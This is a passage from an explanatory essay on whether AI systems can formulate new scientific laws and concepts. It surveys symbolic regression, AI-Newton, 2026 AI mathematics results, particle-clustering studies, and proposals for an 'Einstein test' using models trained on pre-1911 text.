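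Other physicists have already used these results. Brandhuber and colleagues, at Queen Mary University of London, extended the gluon amplitudes to a theory with more symmetry. They did most of the calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed them all themselves. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026) reproduces some of the gluon and graviton amplitudes by another route. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, cites these results as a correction to the usual statement that such amplitudes vanish, though Miller was also preparing a paper with Guevara. Miller draws on the finding that the amplitudes are not zero, which was the physicists' idea. It is too early to say how much physicists will use the model's formula for all n.

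### Formulas from measurements and simulations

The gluon formula came from theory. Programs had already found new formulas in data, and the clearest example is from materials science. Perovskites are crystals with the composition ABX₃, where A is usually a large positive ion, B a smaller one and X a negative ion such as oxygen. Some make good solar cells. Since 1926 chemists have predicted which compounds will form perovskites with Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, which measures how well spheres of the right sizes fit together:

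t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 × (r_B + r_X))

Each r is the radius of an ion, and a t close to 1 suggests a perovskite. Christopher Bartel and colleagues (2019), in *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides*, found that this was right for 74 per cent of 576 compounds that chemists had made and identified. They gave a symbolic regression program the ions' radii and charges and a set of operations. From billions of candidate formulas, it selected

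τ = r_X/r_B − n_A × (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

where n_A is the charge of the A ion. A value below 4.18 predicts a perovskite. Strontium titanate, which is one, has a τ of about 3.8. The new factor was right for 92 per cent of the 576 compounds, and for 91 per cent of 1,034 compounds outside the data used in the search. Materials scientists now use it widely to screen compounds before trying to make them. People chose the inputs, but nobody had proposed the formula, and it is hard to imagine anyone guessing it. The authors can explain roughly why it works, but no theory predicts its exact form.

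Digamber Wadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, used symbolic regression to correct an existing law. Astronomers estimate the mass M of a galaxy cluster from a signal Y, which measures how strongly the cluster's hot gas distorts the background microwave radiation from the early universe. The standard relation makes M proportional to Y^(3/5). The program found that a better estimate is

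M ∝ Y^(3/5) × (1 − A × c)

where c measures how concentrated the gas is towards the centre and A is a fitted constant. For large clusters, this reduced the scatter in the estimated masses by 20 to 30 per cent. There is a sensible explanation, because the cores of clusters vary more than their outskirts. But the program learned the correction from a computer simulation, and the researchers tested it on other simulations with different physics. It is a new statement about simulated clusters, and astronomers need independent mass measurements to find out how well it holds for real ones.

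Wentao Yu and other physicists at Emory University ran an experiment, reported in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), in which they tracked plastic particles floating in an electrically charged gas. They trained a neural network on the particles' paths, using separate parts of the network for drag, forces from the surroundings and forces between particles. The network accounted for the forces with an R² above 0.99. The forces between two particles were not equal and opposite, because the gas flowing past them also carries momentum. Theorists had expected this but had not been able to measure it so precisely.

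The results also contradicted the common theoretical assumptions that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius and that the distance over which the force fades does not depend on the particle's size. The network described the forces accurately, and people inferred the new relations from its description. As a check, the researchers worked out the particles' masses from two separate parts of the model and got consistent answers.

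In cognitive science, a language model has written the generalisations itself. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, the program-writing system that preceded AlphaEvolve, to model records of people, rats and fruit flies choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. For each species, the system wrote a short program that predicted the choices better than the best models psychologists had designed. Each program is a hypothesis about how the animal learns. Better predictions are only modest evidence that the animal's brain works as the program does, for the same reasons that a good fit was weak evidence of the right law on SciLaws-Bench.

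A case from biology shows how hard it can be to judge whether a rule is new. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. They wanted to know how the same piece could reach many different species. Their experiments showed that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, which can infect different bacteria. In 2025, before publishing this finding, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, and within days it ranked the same explanation first.

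The rule was therefore not in the published literature, but the researchers had already found and verified it. The system had also read a 2023 paper in which the same group described the shells taking viral tails. It still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses of different species, but this was a smaller step than the first reports suggested. Boden's hesitation about the girl who had already heard the key ideas applies almost exactly.

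### Patterns in mathematics

Computers have a longer record of proposing generalisations in mathematics, where cases are cheap and exact. The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as e and π. It calculates many candidate expressions to a few digits, keeps the ones that match a constant, and tests those to many more digits. One of its results was

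e / (e − 2) = 4 − 1 / (5 − 2 / (6 − 3 / (7 − …)))

Stopping the formula after one, two and three fractions gives 3.8, 3.786 and 3.7845, which approach the true value of 3.7844. The program proposes formulas but does not prove them. Mathematicians proved some quickly and found that others were already known or followed from known results. People supplied the general form of the formulas, and the program found the whole numbers that fit.

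The division of labour was different in the discovery of the "murmurations" of elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. For each prime number p, mathematicians count the equation's solutions in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by p, and record how far the count is from p + 1. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov were investigating why machine-learning programs could use these numbers to predict a property called the rank so accurately. They averaged the numbers over thousands of curves of the same rank and plotted the averages against p. The averages rose and fell in waves, a bit like a flock of starlings.

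The researchers knew from the programs' success that there was something to find, and Pozdnyakov, then a student, found this pattern by making a plot. None of the programs produced a statement of it. Nina Zubrilina later proved a formula for the waves in a related family of objects, and other mathematicians have found murmurations in several more. Judged by later use, this is one of the most successful cases here, but the machine proposed less in it than in any of the others.

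### Proofs of statements that people had proposed

AI systems produced far more impressive mathematics in 2026 than any of this, but most of it answered questions that people had already asked. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers an OpenAI model's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians had stated precisely in 2000. The proof is a much greater achievement than the gluon formula, but it is weaker evidence that AI can formulate generalisations, because the model did not have to think of the statement.

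OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, is similar. There had been no progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. One result gives the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex body in any number of dimensions. It covers infinitely many cases, so it is a generalisation, but the problem comes from the mathematician Eugène Ehrhart.

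Some of these results refuted generalisations that people had proposed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October, announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also false. According to this hypothesis, the time that any method needs to solve a certain kind of logical puzzle grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Computer scientists had relied on it for more than twenty years to argue that other problems are hard.

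Refuting a generalisation does not necessarily produce a new one, but it can lead to new ones. OpenAI lists five papers by other researchers that followed the Erdős result, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture.

### An exponent that few expected

The exponent of matrix multiplication is harder to classify. A matrix here is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common jobs computers do. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies it by only 7, which gives an exponent of about 2.81. The question is how small the exponent can be. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to write down all n² entries of the product.

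Decades of work had brought the exponent of matrix multiplication down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI's models produced a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, a result outside researchers have since proved independently. In November, he reports, the models proved that no method can do better. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the number of rows and columns in a very large table multiplies the work by about 4.76, compared with 4 for an exponent of 2.

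People had posed this question too, but unlike a conjecture, it did not come with a proposed answer to prove or refute. The answer could have been any number from 2 to 2.37, and the one many specialists favoured was wrong. The result is also a general quantitative statement, since it covers every possible method. To that extent, AI formulated a new law of mathematics as well as proving it. Unlike GPT-5.2 Pro with the gluons, it did not generalise from a set of cases. Once the October method existed, 9/4 was an obvious value to try to prove optimal.

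### Unreported failures

All of these cases are successes, and researchers rarely publish papers about formulas their programs failed to find. The cases show that AI systems can do this kind of work, but not how often they succeed. If one laboratory tried 500 problems with a 2 per cent chance of solving each, and another tried 20 with a 50 per cent chance, each would have about ten successes to publish. Readers who saw only those successes could not tell that the success rates differed.

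OpenAI called its August results "a selection of ten". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. (Willison read this as the cost of each one, but OpenAI's wording suggests a total.) At about $200 a problem, another 490 failed attempts would have cost around $98,000 if they took no longer than the successes, which a large AI company could easily afford. The same question applies to the Erdős result, since eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

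The gluon problem was also handpicked. Strominger chose it because experts had failed to solve it but understood it well enough to explain it clearly to a model. The public knows about the failed attempt the previous spring only because a later model succeeded. If OpenAI invited other physicists whose problems its models couldn't solve, they would have had little reason to write about it.

Announced successes can also turn out not to be new. According to eWeek, OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president who was later an author of both amplitude papers, had posted that the model had solved several open Erdős problems. It had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

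Measuring a success rate requires a list of problems fixed before the attempts begin. Mathematicians from several universities made such a list, called First Proof, in February 2026. It consists of ten research problems that they had solved but not published. According to Anthropic, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved six. Even this rate is hard to interpret, because some of the prompts contained mathematical advice. For one problem, OpenAI's researchers told the model which kind of argument to try and warned it that the set-up would be difficult. All ten problems also had definite statements, so the test measured how well a model can prove a generalisation, not whether it can think of one.

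## Can a machine reach a theory that needs new concepts?

GPT-5.2 Pro built its gluon formula from signs and frequencies that physicists had already defined, and PySR can combine only the columns in its data table. For some of the most important theories in science, someone had to invent the quantity that made the law simple, because it was not in the data.

Energy is a fairly mild case of a new concept. Suppose a ball of mass m = 1 kg slides without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness k = 4 newtons per metre. An experimenter records the spring's stretch, x, and the ball's speed, v.

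| Stretch (m) | Speed (m/s) | ½mv² | ½kx² | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A symbolic regression program could find this constant sum from the recorded columns. But the sum becomes a concept only when someone uses it elsewhere, for instance by replacing the spring's term with one for height and finding that the new total stays constant for a falling ball.

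A quantum number can be further from the data. In the early 1950s physicists were puzzled by particles that formed readily in collisions but took trillions of times longer than expected to decay. Murray Gell-Mann and Kazuhiko Nishijima independently gave each particle a whole number, later called strangeness, whose total the strong force cannot change. The lambda particle has strangeness −1 and one of the kaons has +1, so their total is zero and a collision can create them together. The lambda can decay into ordinary particles, which have strangeness 0, only through the much slower weak force. Physicists inferred strangeness from which reactions happen and which don't, because no instrument measures it directly.

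General relativity went further by replacing the force of gravity with curved space-time, in which falling objects follow the straightest available paths. This changed what distance and time mean, so nobody could have introduced it just by adding a column to a table of data.

### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that forms concepts of the milder kind. The program worked on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, ranging from a single moving ball to four balls joined by four springs. Some of the balls stood for planets. The program received the types of object, the layout of each experiment, and measurements of position, length and time that included random errors, but it did not receive masses, forces or energies.

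In each trial, AI-Newton picks an experiment and a few of its existing concepts, then looks for combinations of them that stay constant or equal zero. If a quantity stays constant in one experiment, the program can save it as a new concept and try it in others. For example, it defined a ball's mass as how far the ball stretches a standard spring when hung from it.

AI-Newton developed the concept of energy in stages. It first derived kinetic energy from experiments with colliding balls, where the total was the same before and after a collision. That law failed in experiments with springs, so the program searched for a simple term to add that would make it hold, and found the energy stored in the spring. Adding similar terms for gravity near the ground and between planets produced the general law of energy conservation. In up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton formed on average about 90 concepts and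 50 general laws, including Newton's second law. It still found the important laws when Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random.

The paper's subtitle says that the program works "without prior physical knowledge", which is true only in a narrow sense. It starts with no laws, but its designers gave it arithmetic, rates of change and templates for several kinds of concept. One template is for a fixed property of an object that a standard experiment can measure, which is a large part of the idea of mass. The designers also programmed it to save any quantity it finds to be conserved and to repair a failed law by adding a term. The simulated worlds made the task easier too, because they contained only springs and gravity. With friction, the program would have had to account for heat.

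AI-Newton built the concepts of mass and energy from positions and times, which partly answers the objection that people choose a discovery program's variables. But it can't form a concept that its language can't express. Fang and colleagues give inertia and the principles of quantum mechanics as examples of ideas that are hard to write as formulas.

AI-Newton also defined mass from how quickly a ball oscillates on a spring. This gave the same values as the definition based on the hanging spring, so the program, which is designed to keep its list of concepts short, dropped one of them. Physicists call the two quantities inertial and gravitational mass. The program only used their equality to remove a duplicate, whereas Einstein thought it needed an explanation, and it became a starting point for general relativity.

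### Sorting particles into families

In *Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI*, Abdelhaq, Piantadosi and Quevedo (2025) looked for quantum numbers in real measurements. The Standard Model is the theory of the elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces. The study used standard statistical methods for grouping similar items, not a language model.

In one analysis, a program took a table of what each particle decays into, compressed each row to a few numbers and plotted them. Baryons, such as the proton and its heavier relatives, fell on one side of the plot and mesons, such as the pion, on the other, because a baryon's chain of decays always ends in a proton or neutron. Physicists express this fact with a conserved quantity, baryon number. The program did not define this quantity, and the researchers coloured the points on the plot by the baryon numbers they already knew.

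In a second analysis, the program used each particle's mass, lifetime and spin to sort the particles into five clusters. These largely matched the families of the Eightfold Way, a scheme from 1961 that led physicists to quarks. But the four families in the data each have a different spin (0, ½, 1 or 3/2), so sorting by spin alone would separate them. To address this objection, Abdelhaq and colleagues added the electron and its relatives, which have the same spin as the proton. The electron and the neutrinos formed their own cluster, but the heavier muon and tau did not join it. The method therefore used more than spin, but separating electrons from protons is easy because a proton is about 1,800 times heavier.

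People also chose which particles to include and how many clusters to make, and they matched the clusters to the known families. An earlier program, described in *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022), had even more help. It found a formula for the masses of such particles, but its inputs included isospin, one of the quantum numbers in the formula.

The Eightfold Way does more than sort particles, as one of its families shows. Particle masses are in megaelectronvolts, the usual unit, and come from the data that Abdelhaq and colleagues used.

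| Particles | Number in the family | Average mass | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delta | 4 | 1,232 | |
| Sigma-star | 3 | 1,385 | 153 |
| Xi-star | 2 | 1,533 | 149 |
| Omega-minus | 1 | 1,672 | 139 |

In 1962 physicists knew of only the first nine particles in the family. The mathematics of the Eightfold Way requires ten, so Gell-Mann predicted the last one, the omega-minus, with a mass about 150 MeV above the xi-stars. Experimenters found it in 1964. A clustering program could not have made this prediction, because it has no rule for how many members a family should have. The study's data also include the omega-minus, even though the study describes them as covering particles known before 1960.

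NYU Abu Dhabi's *New Study Shows AI Recreates Foundations of Particle Physics* presents the work as an independent rediscovery of fundamental principles. Abdelhaq and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they say they did not identify the clusters with any symmetry group and leave quarks and the forces between particles for later work.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said a system that could do this would count as artificial general intelligence.

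The cutoff year greatly affects how hard the test is. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by the end of 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on an observer. In 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light. A model with a complete library from 1911 would start with some of the most important ideas. It would still have to come up with curved space-time, which Einstein took up in 1912, and find the equations. A 1904 cutoff would be a much stricter test than a 1911 one.

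A more detailed protocol, also called the Einstein Test, followed in May 2026. Developers first submit their system, and a committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough and collects what scientists knew beforehand. The examiners explain which problems were unsolved at the time but avoid pointing out clues whose importance became clear only later. The system can request experiments, and a team gives it any results that scientists of the period could have obtained. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical one or better. The protocol does not specify how much time a system should get or how many breakthroughs it should have to reproduce.

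Developers have to train a new model on old text. Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 would be much cheaper, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably keep later knowledge out of a model's answers.

### Models trained on old text

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang [张], 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*, describes a model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained on text from before 1900. The model has about 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable values). When Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the wording of old physics books without connecting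 the ideas.

Even the good answers are weak evidence, because Hla's prompts stated the contradictions that physicists of the time had to notice for themselves. For general relativity, he also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. A modern language model helped with the training, so some of the ideas may have come from that model.

The failures are not very informative either, because the model is weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several models difficult multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent.

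| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than chance on school science questions was unlikely to find general relativity, though the questions' modern wording puts the older models at some disadvantage.

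Old text is scarce. TypewriterLM's training data contain 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Only 70 million of these come from the Royal Society's scientific papers, although the books that make up most of the rest include some science. Both TypewriterLM and Talkie were trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German.

Much of the old text also contains errors, because it was transcribed from scanned pages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

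Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out. Its training text is supposed to end with 1930, but an early version learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the full version learned of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added later. Notices added when books are scanned can get in too. Luo and colleagues mention an older model of Victorian London that sometimes output "Digitized by Google".

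For the Einstein test, even a small leak could spoil the result, since one misdated magazine article about curved space would give away the main idea. Modern material can also leak in through conversation training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an early version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", appear in an old source text.

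Talkie has not made a scientific discovery. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could learn to write computer programs from a few examples, and it managed only very simple ones. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. They estimate that well over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those that produced the mathematical results of 2026. If it failed the Einstein test, nobody could tell whether it was unable to form new concepts or just not good enough at physics.

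### Could data have led to general relativity?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that better training data would not be enough. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction, are rapidly mastering deduction, and lack the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

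His case against induction is that there was almost nothing to learn from. A program that improves by reducing its errors needs errors to reduce, and Newton's law of gravitation had hardly any. The one known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turns faster than the law predicts by less than one degree every 8,000 years. Astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. They measured the bending of starlight near the Sun only after Einstein had finished general relativity.

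Deduction would not have been enough either, because it needs premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. He thinks it might even have corrected the mistake that led Einstein and Marcel Grossmann to abandon a nearly correct version in 1913. But Einstein first had to come up with the assumptions, and Zahavy says he did so by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no such experience, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results.

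Zahavy argues convincingly that nobody would have found general relativity by fitting curves to planetary orbits. That doesn't rule out a language model finding it, because a model can also learn from contradictions between theories. Burtsev, He and colleagues point out in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (2026) that special relativity began with such a contradiction, between mechanics and the theory of light. Zahavy agrees that an AI system could plausibly notice that contradiction, but thinks choosing the right new assumptions is a separate and harder step.

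The claim about bodily experience is weaker. Einstein imagined a fall, but there may be other routes to the theory. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that if language-based systems make scientific discoveries, this will be evidence that such reasoning does not need an explicit model of the world. Some of Zahavy's evidence is also out of date, including 2024 studies in which language models struggled with arithmetic.

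The mathematics of 2026 is relevant but does not settle the question, because Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the study of simulated orbits, considers OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture about unit distances a real conceptual advance. Zhang reports him as saying that the model introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

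Vulcan also shows that abduction is not enough. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He later used the same reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. In DiscoverPhysics, agents did not make even this kind of inference, since neither of the two best models ever proposed invisible particles.

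### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that something is missing but do not think it is creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | What is new | Human example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | AlphaFold's protein structures |
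| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | The gluon formula |
| C | A principle or mathematical framework | General relativity | None |

In their view, a program that can search a large enough space can easily generate new ideas. The hard part is judging which ideas are worth years of work (Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade). Good physicists develop a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so language models have little to learn it from. Burtsev and colleagues similarly say that AI systems lack "taste". Shalyt and colleagues add that developers train models to give answers most experts would accept, and a revolutionary idea usually looks wrong to experts at first.

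This explanation is plausible, but the empty space in the table is only weak evidence for it. Physicists make very few discoveries of this kind, perhaps a handful in a century, and language models have been able to do research-level physics for only a short time. The categories are also less clear-cut than they look. One of the paper's examples of Category C is conservative matrix fields, a framework that unifies many formulas for constants such as π and e. People recognised the framework while studying formulas that a computer search had produced.

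Something similar happened in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomials can undo the effect of other polynomials. The construction was hard to understand at first, but people worked out the geometry behind it and extended it to an infinite family of counterexamples. People supplied the general idea, working from the model's example, though Shalyt and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI can be creative.

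Shalyt and colleagues also claim that AI in physics is moving away from theory, from early programs that found equations to recent ones that only predict. They describe this as a change in what kind of work gets the most attention, not a rule about how AI must develop. The gluon and graviton formulas of 2026 are exceptions to the trend.

One proposal for helping AI systems reach Category C is a program that would propose temporary axioms, such as a new symmetry, use computer algebra to work out their consequences, and revise the axioms wherever those consequences contradicted the data or each other. AI-Newton already does something similar on a small scale when it adds a term to a failed law. The proposed program would also have to replace laws that still work, as Einstein did with Newton's.

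Shalyt and colleagues also consider whether AI systems might fail to find new theories in physics because the remaining ones are too complicated or impossible to test. They suggest trying the systems on invented worlds and on historical discoveries. If the systems found simple new theories there but not in current physics, the difficulty might lie partly in physics itself. No system has yet done well enough on either kind of test for anyone to draw that conclusion.
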